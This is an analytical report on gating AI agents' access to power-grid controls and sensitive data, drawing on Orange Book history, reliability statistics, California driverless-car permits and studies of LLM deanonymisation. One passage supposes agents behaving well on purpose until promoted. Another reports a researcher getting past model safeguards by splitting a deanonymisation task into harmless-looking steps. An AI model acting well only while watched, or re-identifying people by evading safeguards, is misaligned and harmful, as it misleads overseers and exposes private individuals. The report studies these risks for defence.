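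Landwehr and Lubbes also suggest using the method in reverse. If a project planned on a B2 computer but could get only a B1, its engineers could work out which functions to remove to compensate. This is a useful precedent for combining grades with limits on actions. For example, a distributor could accept a less thoroughly tested agent if the grid controller allowed it very few commands.

The Yellow Book began as guidance. A later Department of Defense directive set mandatory minimum requirements for the department's computer systems and used the same risk index.

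### Arguments over what the words meant

The 1982 draft named IBM's RACF as an example of class C2, but when the centre finished evaluating it in 1984, it awarded only C1. According to Lipner, people at the time blamed "object reuse", the requirement that new files not contain data left over from deleted ones. IBM's engineers thought that clearing the old data would slow the computer too much, though a rival product did it and got C2. Schaefer, who presented IBM with its certificate, remembers instead that RACF missed C2 because customers could switch off its record of user activity.

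The authors had removed these examples before publication, so the evaluators had only the text. C2 computers had to control access to "named objects", such as files and programs. Evaluators and manufacturers disagreed about whether this included the channels that running programs use to pass messages to one another. They also disagreed about how far to apply the login rules to operators who worked in the machine room and could simply pick up the printouts. An online forum for such questions collected more than 2,500 entries between 1985 and 2000. In one entry from 1988, "security relevant" meant anything that "the evaluation community feels may be relevant".

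Schaefer found that the people who wrote the criteria often disagreed about what their own terms meant, so they could not settle these arguments. The centre began to treat each ruling as a precedent, as a court would. A ruling took weeks, months or sometimes years and usually added a requirement, which became known as "criteria creep". A manufacturer choosing between two designs could get no reliable answer until the ruling arrived. Some manufacturers gave up on a product because its hardware had become obsolete while they waited.

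Missing one requirement could also lower a product's rating by several classes. Schaefer describes a secure version of an IBM system that met A1's requirements for structure and mathematical verification. The system ran several simulated computers on one machine, and its security core couldn't distinguish between people sharing the same simulated computer. It would therefore have failed the C1 rules on individual users and received a D, the same class as a product with no security.

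The Orange Book required little design documentation for C2 and B1, but by the mid-1980s evaluators were demanding much more because they couldn't otherwise understand the products. Lipner writes that manufacturers added staff or hired contractors to produce documents that satisfied the evaluators but did not guide the engineers. The documents were mainly evidence that the manufacturer could afford to write them, though this was not deliberate cheating.

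### Few products in the upper classes

The centre expected manufacturers to start at C2, move quickly to B1 and then build the B2 to A1 systems that the military really wanted. Its staff called B1 "training wheels". By 1990, only two general-purpose operating systems, Multics and SCOMP, had reached B2 or above. Lipner's figures give these totals for completed evaluations:

| Class | 1984–1990 | 1991–1998 | Total |
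|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C2 | 12 | 20 | 32 |
| B1 | 4 | 24 | 28 |
| B2 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| B3 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| A1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| All | 20 | 56 | 76 |

C2 and B1 account for 60 of the 76 evaluations. The table counts several products more than once because new versions were evaluated again, and it includes some databases and network components. At least four of the 12 evaluations at B2 or above after 1990 were for versions of SCOMP and Secure Xenix. Lipner says that manufacturers started no new systems for those classes.

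The main reason was lack of demand. Commercial customers did not want sensitivity labels, and the government was too small a market to change how manufacturers designed their products. Digital Equipment cancelled its high-security system in 1990 because too few customers would buy it. IBM built a B2 version of the Xenix operating system and then gave it away to a consulting company. The labels could also make work very awkward, and an email system the military tried them on was almost unusable.

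Military purchasing helped less than expected. Schaefer recalls that when the Air Force asked for a B2 system, a purchasing officer refused because only Multics qualified, which made the requirement anti-competitive. Other buyers demanded A1 for jobs where B1 would have been enough, and at least one asked for A2, a class dropped before the criteria were published. The centre could not persuade its own director or most of its office chiefs to use the products on its list. A regulator that required a top-stage certificate for grid control could face the purchasing officer's objection if only one AI agent had earned the certificate.

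The centre then lowered its aim to C2. Under the slogan "C2 by '92", a 1987 policy required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems. Most manufacturers had their standard operating systems evaluated at C2, so government customers could hardly avoid buying an evaluated system. But many products arrived late. Of the 76 evaluations, 46 finished after 1992, 17 of them in 1994.

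### Networks and the Common Criteria

While the evaluators worked through their list, customers were connecting their computers to one another. The National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) reports that no computer rated by then had been evaluated with network software. Connecting a rated computer to a network formally voided its rating and added untested software that was critical to its security. Evaluated versions were also often several releases behind the ones on sale. The centre created a quicker procedure for updates to C2 and B1 products but never agreed on one for the higher classes while Schaefer was there.

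The Council also thought that the simple ratings misled inexperienced buyers into believing they could solve a complex security problem by choosing a product with the right class. Some wanted a whole network of computers from different manufacturers to "be B1", although the classes could not describe such a network. The Council recommended separating the requirements to some extent, so that a product could get credit for features outside the fixed classes. Schaefer still defends the fixed classes, arguing that even sophisticated buyers struggle to compare products with different combinations of requirements.

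Only American manufacturers could apply to the centre, so other countries set up their own schemes and some manufacturers had to be evaluated twice. In 1999 a shared standard, the Common Criteria, replaced both the Orange Book and its European counterpart. By the time of Lipner's history, 17 countries carried out evaluations under it and nine more accepted the results. The Common Criteria dropped the Orange Book's single scale of grades, but early evaluations still required extensive documentation.

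In the late 1990s, independent researchers began to publish flaws in commercial software, and according to Lipner, evaluated products "fared no better under attack than any others". He gives no attack rates, and his finding is probably weak evidence about the highest classes, because most evaluated products were C2 or B1 and the military had described only B2 and above as resistant to penetration. In 2014 the American body running the Common Criteria decided that broad evaluations of operating systems were not worth their cost, and limited them to tests of specific features.

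Lipner argues that the scheme partly succeeded. Most major manufacturers sought a C2 rating, and the protections it required, such as access controls on files, are now common. The scheme also made manufacturers take security more seriously and eventually led governments to cooperate on evaluation. But manufacturers might have added the same features anyway. Lipner thinks the drawbacks outweighed the benefits, partly because researchers spent years on labels and formal models that few customers used.

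### What carries over to AI systems

The disputes over wording would probably be worse for AI. Most engineers could agree on what a file was, yet they still argued for years about which objects a C2 computer had to protect. A certifier of AI agents would have to define much vaguer terms, such as a "critical incident" or an "accurate" recommendation. Publishing several real agents as examples, with the stage each deserves, and keeping them in the final rules would let evaluators compare new agents with them. If an example later failed its own stage, as RACF did, the certifier would at least know that the rules no longer matched their intent.

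The Yellow Book's practice of basing requirements on the setting is also worth copying. The basic rule for stage-gated access doesn't depend on who can send the agent text or read its answers. A distributor could require a higher stage when the agent reads contractors' notes than when it reads only measurements from the company's own sensors.

A gate at the top tier of access may not lead developers to build better AI systems if few customers need them. Electricity distributors are likely to be a small share of the customers for a general-purpose model, just as the government was a small share of the market for operating systems, and a developer may decide that their business does not justify a redesign. Either access to the grid would have to be valuable enough to pay for the redesign, or a specialist firm would have to build an agent for that market.

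The strongest evidence behind an A1 rating is not available for a trained model. Engineers designed SCOMP to a specification, and evaluators could check the design against a mathematical statement of the rules it had to enforce. A developer can write down how a language model should behave, but the behaviour comes from training, and an evaluator cannot identify the part of the model that enforces each rule. Evaluators therefore have to rely more on testing, which was unreliable even for conventional systems. Schaefer recalls that in the 1970s, when one team of testers had failed to break into a system, a new team could generally do so within a couple of weeks.

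The Orange Book's methods suit the software around the model much better. A grid controller that checks an agent's commands is an ordinary program that engineers can design to a specification. It could meet the main requirements of class B3 by checking every command, resisting tampering and being simple enough to analyse. The distributor would then have strong evidence about what the agent cannot do, though still only weak evidence about what it will choose to do.

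A computer's record in use also had no effect on its Orange Book grade. A C2 computer that ran for ten years without a leak was still C2, and to reach B1 its manufacturer had to add sensitivity labels and submit the product again. The National Research Council came closer to earned trust when it proposed that independent experts review a product's design before release and then judge how well it was built from incidents in use. That would have been quicker and cheaper, but the Council accepted that early customers would not get the full benefit of evaluation. If the product were an AI agent that operates a power grid's switches, those early customers would include everyone connected to the first grid that used it.

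## Does a clean record at one stage justify the next?

The Orange Book did not count years of trouble-free use in a computer's favor, but under stage-gated access an agent moves up partly because nothing has gone wrong so far. Engineers who assess aircraft, nuclear reactors and driverless cars have argued for more than thirty years about how much a clean record proves. It can prove a good deal about common failures but almost nothing about very rare ones.

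### The rule of three

Suppose that every switching operation an agent carries out has the same small chance *p* of causing a critical incident, and that the outcome of one operation doesn't affect the next. The chance of *n* operations without an incident is

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5% and take logarithms, which gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

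*p* ≈ 3/*n*

By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the incident rate after n operations without an incident is about 3/n. The bound is about 3% after 100 clean operations and 0.3% after 1,000. The true rate may be far lower, but if it were equal to the bound, the chance of a record this clean would be about 5%.

The rule also applies to time. The Agentic Trust Framework requires eight weeks without a critical incident before an agent becomes a Principal. Eight clean weeks give an upper bound of 3 ÷ 8 incidents a week, or about 19.5 a year. To show that the rate is below one incident in ten years, the agent would need 3 ÷ 0.1 = 30 clean years, or 30 clean system-years spread over several independent agents. The table shows how often agents with different true rates would pass each test.

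| True rate of critical incidents | Chance of passing eight clean weeks | Chance of passing 30 clean system-years |
|---|---|---|
| 20 a year | 5% | Practically none |
| 6 a year | 40% | Practically none |
| 1 a year | 86% | Practically none |
| 1 in 10 years | 98% | 5% |
| 1 in 30 years | 99.5% | 37% |
| 1 in 100 years | 99.8% | 74% |

The eight-week gate stops most agents that fail about once a fortnight, but lets through most of those that fail once a year. An agent that fails once in 30 years is three times better than the target, but would still fail the longer test 63% of the time. A certifier who wants strong proof from a record alone therefore has to reject many good agents.

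Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, approach the problem by asking what an observer with no prior knowledge of a program should expect after a failure-free period *t*<sub>0</sub>. The chance of a further period *t* without failure is

*t*<sub>0</sub> / (*t*<sub>0</sub> + *t*)

After eight clean weeks, the chance of another eight is therefore 50%, and the chance that the next year is clean is 8 ÷ (8 + 52), or 13%. A distributor usually also has evidence about its agent from tests or an audit, but then most of its confidence comes from that evidence rather than from the eight weeks.

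### Why copies of one model add little

Thirty system-years could mean one agent running for 30 years or 360 agents running for a month. A large fleet accumulates system-years faster, but the rule of three requires independent trials, and copies of one model share its flaws. If a thousand agents work through the same mild week in May, they have mostly faced the same easy problem a thousand times. If the model then misjudges a storm, many of them may fail on the same night.

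Even separately built programs tend to fail on the same inputs. Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which different teams wrote versions of the same software, in the hope that when one version failed, another would work. Reliability improved much less than it would have if the versions had failed independently. One reason is that some inputs are harder than others, so if one team's program fails on an input, another team's is more likely to fail on it too. Copies of one model have this problem and also have identical weights.

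Survey statisticians use a correction for overlapping evidence that gives a rough idea of the loss. If the outcomes of *n* agents have a correlation of *ρ*, they are worth about

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent agents. With a correlation of 0.1, a thousand agents count as ten. With 0.01 they count as 91. Nobody knows the right figure for agents on a power grid, and a long quiet period is a poor way to find out. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that an assessor who doubts whether tests are independent should eventually become less confident as failure-free tests pile up. An unbroken run of successes is also what one would see if each test largely repeated the one before.

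Running many copies of an agent is still useful for finding local problems. A thousand substations have different equipment, maps and contractors, and running the agent at all of them tests whether it can handle those differences, which a single site can't do. A certifier could give credit for the variety of conditions in the record, such as the number of separate storms, and much less for the number of copies running during each storm.

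### Failures too rare to test for

The best-known results on this subject come from aviation, where regulators wanted less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Butler and Finelli's 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* calculated how long engineers would have to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Such a system would fail about once in ten billion hours, so testing a single copy until it failed would take 1.1 million years on average. Testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years to produce one failure, assuming that the copies fail independently, and one failure is too few for a reliable estimate.

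Finding and fixing faults improves reliability more slowly as testing goes on. Littlewood and Strigini examined test data from a command and control system whose engineers fixed a fault after each failure. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time rose almost twelvefold, but the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Testing reveals the faults that cause frequent failures first, and the rest are harder to find. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

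A developer's past successes are also weaker evidence of safety than one might expect. If all *n* products of a development method have been safe, an observer who started with no opinion should put the chance that the next is safe at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). For a developer that has produced five safe agents, that is 6/7, or about 86%, and this estimate applies only if the sixth agent resembles the first five.

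Electricity distributors have an advantage over aircraft makers in testing because their decisions are less frequent. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a test takes a tenth of a second and the real system receives only one input a day, the expected testing time for their target falls to 1.3 years. If a distributor's agent makes one switching decision a day and the target is one critical incident in ten years, or 3,650 decisions, the rule of three requires about 11,000 simulated decisions without a critical error. At ten seconds each, these would take about 30 hours.

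The difficulty then is whether the simulator is good enough. Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a look back at their earlier paper, notes that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, but that doubts about the test equipment and the program that marks the answers had become more important. The simulator also has to present each kind of decision about as often as it comes up in real use. If it leaves out flooded substations and misleading contractors' notes, the agent's 11,000 clean decisions are no evidence that it can handle them. Attackers make this worse because they look for situations that the tests left out.

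Regulators handle the limits of testing differently. Civil aviation authorities in the West accept evidence that the developer followed good practice, without asking for statistical proof that the software meets the one-in-a-billion target. Britain's nuclear regulator asks for good practice and for independent checks that include statistical testing, although the individual systems it assesses usually have less extreme targets. Littlewood and Strigini argue that how much anyone can show depends on the system and the evidence available, so no fixed number marks the limit. Where the evidence falls short, they want society to decide openly whether to accept the risk, instead of overstating what the evidence shows.

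### Building confidence in small steps

Supporters of staged access can reasonably reply that a distributor doesn't have to prove an agent will be safe for 30 years before letting it work for another month. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) gives a method for assessing how likely a system is to get through a limited amount of future operation safely, given its clean record and what the assessor believed at the start.

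Let *P* be the assessor's belief, before the agent starts work, that it has no fault that could cause a mishap. Let *x* be the chance that a faulty agent would have got through the past period anyway, and let the future period be *k* times as long as the past one. After a clean record, the chance of a clean future is

[*P* + (1 − *P*)*x*<sup>1+*k*</sup>] / [*P* + (1 − *P*)*x*]

Nobody knows *x*, so the method uses the value that gives the most pessimistic answer. If *P* is 82% and the future period is as long as the past one, that value is about 0.48. It describes an agent with faults serious enough to cause trouble soon, but with a nearly even chance of not having shown them yet. Even then, the chance of a clean future is 95%.

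The next table applies results from Bishop and colleagues to an agent with eight clean weeks.

| Further clean operation wanted | Initial belief needed for 90% confidence | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 1% | 7% | 53% |
| 11 days | 26% | 50% | 86% |
| 4 weeks | 52% | 72% | 93% |
| 8 weeks | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| 40 weeks | 84% | 92% | 98% |
| 80 weeks | 86% | 93% | 99% |

A clean record provides much of the justification for a short extension but very little for a long one. An assessor who starts out thinking the agent is as likely to be faulty as not can be 95% confident that the record will stay clean for the next 11 days. To be equally confident about the next 80 weeks, the assessor must start out 93% sure that the agent is not faulty.

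If the 11 days pass without trouble, the longer record can support a longer extension next time. Aircraft arguably enter service this way. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) points out that flight tests before certification might amount to a thousand flights, while one family of aircraft had already made more than 62 million. The tests can't support a forecast for the whole life of the type, but they may support one for the first six months with a small fleet, and that experience then supports a larger fleet for the next six.

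The risk still accumulates over the steps, however. An assessor who starts at 50% and extends the agent's time by a fifth at each step needs about ten steps to get from eight weeks to a year. Each step carries a risk of up to 5%, and the same pessimistic formula gives a 36% chance of at least one mishap over the whole period. Because the distributor would stop at the first mishap, the method limits how much the distributor exposes to an untested agent at any one time, but it doesn't make a first mishap unlikely.

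Expanding the fleet also shortens the period that the confidence covers. Bishop and colleagues give the example of five vehicles that run for two years without a mishap, and a system strong enough for *k* = 5. Applied to agents at five substations, this gives 95% confidence in ten more mishap-free years at those five. If the distributor adds ten substations every month, the same confidence covers only about ten months, because more agents are running. Adding three a month for the first year extends this to about 15 months. The period starts to grow again as long as nothing goes wrong. A certificate based on this method would therefore need to limit how fast its holder may expand.

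The answer depends on *P*, which experts have misjudged before. Bishop and colleagues report that early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and that the first version of the Ariane 5 control system was certain to destroy the rocket. Both had gone through expensive checks. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt on Arguments for High Dependability* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as other cases where safety assessments were badly wrong. Strigini (2025) shows how much the possibility of such errors can raise the estimated risk. Suppose an analysis puts the risk per mission at one in ten million, but there is a 10% chance that the analysis is wrong and the true risk is one in a hundred. The risk to plan for is then 0.9 × 10<sup>−7</sup> + 0.1 × 10<sup>−2</sup>, or about one in a thousand.

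A high *P* is hard to defend for an agent built on a language model, because few engineers would believe that such a model has no dangerous faults. Bishop and colleagues concede the same about self-driving cars on public roads. They offer a weaker version in which the assessor believes only that the failure rate is below some very low figure, but its forecasts hold only for short periods unless other evidence keeps improving. They think the full method suits simple machines in controlled places, such as an autonomous crane in a factory, and perhaps simple safety monitors that can override a more complicated system. On a power grid, the controller that checks the agent's commands fits this description best. A distributor could reasonably be 90% sure that a short, well-tested program never lets through a command that would cut off more than 200 homes.

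### New powers and new versions

All these calculations assume that the future resembles the past, but promotion deliberately changes the agent's work. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an agent that becomes a Principal may negotiate its own boundaries within company policy, ask for temporary extra privileges and coordinate complex work among several agents. A Senior agent does none of this on its own authority, so its eight clean weeks don't test how it would use these powers. For them, the *n* in the rule of three is zero, and the rule gives no upper limit on the failure rate.

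The step from Junior to Senior has a different problem. A person approves everything a Junior agent does, so a clean record reflects the engineer's judgment as well as the agent's. If the agent proposes five dangerous switching operations and the engineer rejects all five, the incident count is still zero. The useful figure is the number of proposals that would have caused an incident if approved. A distributor can collect it only if engineers notice every bad proposal and record why they refused it.

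Evidence from one setting can count in another, but usually for much less. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) works through an example in which a driverless vehicle moves to a new area. After 200 clean scenarios in the new area, the assessor's confidence that the vehicle is safe enough is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 clean scenarios from the old area raises it to only 89.9%, and adding more from the old area would make almost no difference. The new area is also easier, with difficult conditions in 9% of scenarios instead of 14%. An agent that gains access to switching commands is moving to harder work, so its old record should probably count for even less.

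Updates undermine the inference from a clean record even when the job stays the same. Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make a program, and that the only way to gain confidence in a repair seems to be to run the software for a long time without seeing a failure from it. A new version of a language model is a much larger change than a repair. If the developer releases one every two months and each agent's record starts again with each release, no record exceeds two months, and the upper bound on an agent's incident rate never falls below 18 a year. To show a rate below one incident in ten years before the next release, the certifier would need 180 independent agents to run for the full two months without an incident.

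Resetting the record to zero is too harsh if there is good reason to think the new version is at least as safe. In that case, Bishop and colleagues accept the old record as a cautious estimate for the new version. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes later work that combines evidence from before and after a change when data on the new version is scarce. These approaches all require some evidence that the change was for the better. A distributor could gather some of that evidence by running the new model alongside the old one for a few months, keeping the old model in control while engineers study every case in which the new one would have acted differently. The distributor could instead refuse updates and keep an old model with a long record, but it would miss improvements such as better resistance to prompt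 injection.

### California's three permits

California has run staged access for driverless cars for years, with separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one and commercial deployment. On 28 April 2026, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules that extend the scheme to heavy trucks and set a minimum mileage for each phase of testing (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026).

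| Permit | What it allows | Ordinary cars | Heavy trucks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | A trained driver sits at the wheel, ready to take over; no paying passengers | 50,000 miles before moving on | 500,000 miles before moving on |
| Driverless testing | Nobody in the driver's seat; no paying passengers | 50,000 miles before moving on | 500,000 miles before moving on |
| Deployment | Commercial use on stated roads and in stated conditions | 25,000 more test miles to change those conditions | 250,000 more test miles to change those conditions |

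Mileage is only one of the requirements for moving to the next stage. Under the California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.7 Regulations*, a manufacturer must test its cars under controlled conditions before they go on public roads and tell the DMV which software version each test car runs. It must also submit a safety case at every stage, covering matters such as cybersecurity and risks specific to AI. The DMV may have outside experts review the safety case.

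The required miles are far too few to show that a car is as safe as a human driver. Americans have roughly one fatal accident per 100 million miles. Bishop and colleagues cite a calculation that a car would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it does no worse. A car that reaches deployment in California may have driven 100,000 miles. A car that killed people a hundred times as often as the average driver would still have about a 90% chance of covering that distance without a death. Even an assessor who was already 90% sure that the car was a hundred times safer than the target would need 69 million miles.

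Driving 100,000 miles without a particular kind of failure can show that it happens less than about once in 33,000 miles. That is enough to keep out cars that regularly run red lights. For rarer dangers, the DMV has to rely on the safety case and its own judgment. The law firm Covington's analysis, *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), notes that the DMV may grant a deployment permit only if testing convinces it that the system poses no "unreasonable risk", a term the rules don't define.

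California has also changed what manufacturers must report. They used to report every time a test car left autonomous mode, including when the driver took over as a precaution. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the department dropped these reports because they gave no meaningful insight into safety. A cautious driver produced more of them than a careless one. For cars with a test driver, manufacturers now report when the driver takes over because the system has malfunctioned or degraded. Operators of grid agents could make the same mistake by counting every time an engineer overrules the agent, which would reward engineers for not interfering.

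The best evidence on safety comes after deployment, when fleets cover much longer distances. Even then, a thousand cars that each drive 50,000 miles a year would need five and a half years without a death to reach 275 million miles. Crashes with minor injuries are far more common than deaths, so researchers can get reliable figures for them much sooner, but a car could be good at avoiding minor crashes and still make a rare deadly mistake. If a manufacturer had few crashes after deployment, that would show that its cars are safe, but not that the permits made them so, since a careful company might have done as well without them. To test the permits, researchers would need to check whether cars with fewer failures in testing had fewer crashes in service. They would also need manufacturers to report honestly, which Cruise failed to do in 2023 when it withheld evidence about a crash from the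 DMV.

### What would have to hold for a power grid

Driverless cars suit this kind of staging better than most AI agents do. A car does the same job on the same streets with or without someone at the wheel, and California DMV's *Order to Adopt* requires manufacturers to collect test miles throughout the conditions in which they intend to operate. For a grid agent, the nearest equivalent is a trial in which it recommends switching operations to an engineer, who supervises it as a test driver supervises a car.

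The trial would also have to cover the seasons in which the agent will be used. Bishop and colleagues warn against using a summer's operation to predict safety in winter, and the distributor bought its agent for cold evenings. Eight clean weeks in summer would be almost no evidence of safety in January. Requiring at least one full winter would be better than requiring a set number of weeks.

California requires manufacturers of autonomous vehicles to report collisions, system failures, hard braking and miles driven, so the DMV can calculate incident rates. No single distributor will see enough incidents to do that. If twenty companies use the same model, they would need to pool their reports, including near misses and the hours each agent was running. A serious incident at one company should count against the model at all of them. Companies may resist because the reports would reveal weaknesses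 in their networks. A regulator could keep the details confidential and publish the rates.

The harm from a single failure also has to be small enough to learn from. A car crash can kill several people, but a flaw may show up in one car before it shows up in a thousand, and the DMV can then limit the fleet's size, speed or area, or the weather it drives in. One wrong switching command could black out a district. If the grid controller caps each command and the total effect of all commands, early failures stay small and the distributor can tighten the limits after the first one. Without those caps, the first failure to reveal a flaw might be the kind the scheme was meant to prevent.

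Researchers could measure whether records predict safe conduct after promotion. A certifier could follow a few hundred promoted agents from different developers and compare those with the best records at the earlier stage with those that only just passed. Suppose the first group averages one minor incident per agent every two years and the second averages one a year. With ten system-years in each group, the expected counts are 5 and 10, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With a hundred system-years in each, they are 50 and 100, a difference that would be hard to attribute to chance. The certifier could also randomly assign eligible agents to short or long trial periods, as long as the controller kept their mistakes small. This would test the gate more directly, but it assumes that agents don't behave well on purpose until they are promoted.

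A study like this would answer the question for incidents that happen every year or two, but not for a region-wide blackout, which might happen once in several decades. To prevent one, the distributor would have to rely on a controller that blocks the commands that could cause it.

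## Do the data tiers hold against a capable system?

A controller can block a dangerous switching command, but it can't undo an agent's reading of a record, so a stage-gated scheme relies on its tiers to protect data. It assumes that open data is safe with any system, and that anonymised data is safe with one that has passed a first set of tests. Both assumptions hold only if a dataset's sensitivity is fixed, but recent research suggests that it depends partly on which system reads the data.

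### How linking records identifies people

In 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental company, published about 100 million film ratings for a competition to improve its recommendations. It had replaced usernames with random numbers. The figures in *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook on machine learning, imply that the average subscriber had rated only about 200 of the 17,770 films.

Such a short list is usually unique. Suppose that one subscriber in 100 has rated each of three films, and that people choose films independently. Among 500,000 subscribers, the number who would have rated all three by chance is

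500,000 × (1/100)<sup>3</sup> = 0.5

Anyone who knows that a colleague rated those three films can therefore probably find the colleague's record and see every other film the colleague rated. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008) write in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* that any fact an attacker happens to know becomes an identifier. Their program scores every record against those facts and picks the best match if it is close enough. It needed two to eight ratings per person, and it still worked when the dates were off by two weeks or some ratings were wrong. They used public reviews on the film site IMDb to find the records of known users and inferred those users' apparent political preferences.

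The same method should work on smart-meter records. A neighbour might know three separate weeks last year when a family was away. If 5% of homes are empty in any given week, only one home in 8,000 would be empty in all three by chance. The neighbour could pick out the family's record from several thousand and then see when the family got up, went to work and went to bed for the rest of the year.

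### Language models that name people from text

Linking anonymized data to a person used to require tables of numbers or a patient investigator, but language models can do it with ordinary prose. In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about how people use AI at work, with some details redacted. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, used one model to pick out the 24 scientists who discussed published work, then had another search the web for the publications. The second model found the right publications for six of the scientists. Each attempt cost less than $0.50 and took about four minutes. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

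In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tried to deanonymize the same interviews and also ran a test with known answers. They selected users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, removed the identifying details, and asked an AI agent to find out who each person was.

*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) is the largest test. Wen and Li had a model write 822 invented interviews from the public web pages of real people, so they knew who each interview was based on. Human judges could not tell these interviews from real ones. Wen and Li then tested 15 combinations of models and settings, most allowing up to ten web searches per interview.

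| Study | People to identify | Correctly identified | False matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li | 24 scientists interviewed by Anthropic | 6 (25%) | 1 confident match that Li did not count |
| Lermen and colleagues | 33 scientists from the same interviews | 9 (27%) | 2 |
| Lermen and colleagues | 338 Hacker News users | 226 (67%) | 25 |
| Wen and Li | 822 people behind invented interviews | 47–48% for the five best set-ups | 3–11% of the confident answers from six strong set-ups |

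These rates are probably higher than an attacker would achieve on an ordinary dataset. People who link their accounts to their real names haven't tried hard to hide, and everyone behind the invented interviews had a public web page. When Wen and Li examined all 1,250 of Anthropic's real interviews, they could verify only 43 matches, or 3.4%. Anonymisation can also work better on other kinds of text. Lermen and colleagues cite a study in which even the best models struggled to name people in anonymised court decisions.

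False matches matter too, because they can attach somebody's private records to the wrong person. Suppose 100 of 10,000 people in a dataset are findable, and a system correctly names half of them but also gives a wrong name to 1% of the other 9,900. It produces 50 right names and 99 wrong ones. An attacker can raise the share of correct names by keeping only high-confidence answers. In the six strong set-ups that Wen and Li tested, this raised the share from 18–45% to 89–97%.

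The usual defences gave limited protection. Wen and Li masked the named people, places and organisations in a sample of interviews whose speakers models had already identified. At least one model still identified the speaker in 85% of them. Telling the models to protect privacy reduced accuracy from 75% to 22%, but in 37% of the answers that withheld the name, the model had already found it during its search. Checking each request may not help much either, since Li got past the models' safeguards by dividing the job into harmless-looking steps.

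### The same data with different readers

Lermen and colleagues also ran a test that separates the effect of the data from the effect of the method used to search it. They took 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for the same people among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. The table shows how many people each method found when 99% of its matches had to be correct.

| Method | People found |
|---|---|
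| Matching of the kind used on Netflix's data | 0.1% |
| Search for profiles with similar meaning | 4.4% |
| The same search, then a language model at low reasoning effort | 36.0% |
| The same search, then a language model at high reasoning effort | 45.1% |

The accounts were the same throughout. A data officer who tested them with the first method would have called them anonymous, but a more capable system would have shown that they were not. A dataset therefore becomes more sensitive as the systems that read it become more capable.

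The basic rule for stage-gated access compares a resource's fixed tier, *t*, with the agent's maximum, *m*. If sensitivity depends on the reader, the tier has to depend on both the dataset *d* and the system *s*, and the server should refuse whenever

*t*(*d*, *s*) > *m*

If *t* is fixed, the gate could even increase the risk of re-identification. More capable agents pass accuracy tests more easily, so the agents most likely to gain access to anonymised records are also the best able to identify the people in them.

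The risk also depends on what else the agent can access. The model Kimi K3 gave a confident name for 39% of Wen and Li's interviews with web search and 12% without it, though the names it gave without search were about as accurate. An electricity distributor could therefore let its agent read household records only in a session with no connection to the web or the customer database. This restriction resembles Meta's Rule of Two, and it would hinder the agent little if its only task is to find overloaded transformers.

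None of these studies used meter readings, and a language model may not be especially good at matching long columns of numbers. But it can write a program to do the matching, and it can search the web for facts to match against the readings. Li also points out that the risk from anonymised records grows after their release, as people publish more and models improve.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, avoids the problem of guessing how clever the reader is. In its simplest form, the distributor keeps the records and adds random noise to every answer it gives. Let *D* and *D*′ be two datasets that differ only in one household's record, and let *M* be the procedure that produces the noisy answer. *M* is *ε*-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible answers *S*,

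Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e<sup>ε</sup>* × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*]

The number *ε* (epsilon) limits how much one household's record can change the chance of any answer. At *ε* = 0 no record has any effect, so the answer is useless.

Suppose an agent asks how many of 1,000 homes were empty last Tuesday. The true answer is 41 if the Smiths were away and 40 if they were at home. An agent that already knows about the other 999 homes could use an exact count to work out whether the Smiths were away. To prevent this, the distributor adds a random number to the count, drawn from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/*ε* (a bell-like curve with a sharp peak). The table shows what the agent can conclude from the altered count if it initially thought there was a 50% chance that they were away.

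| *ε* | Largest change in the odds | Highest belief after the answer | Typical error in the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 times | 52.5% | 14 homes |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 73% | 1.4 homes |
| 5 | 148 times | 99.3% | 0.3 homes |

The guarantee holds for any reader, even one with a better model, a faster computer or a second dataset. Each conclusion an agent might draw from the noisy answer corresponds to a set of answers that lead to it, and the inequality covers every such set. But the guarantee covers only what the Smiths' own record adds. If everyone on their street goes away in August, an agent can infer that the Smiths probably do too, whether or not their record is in the data.

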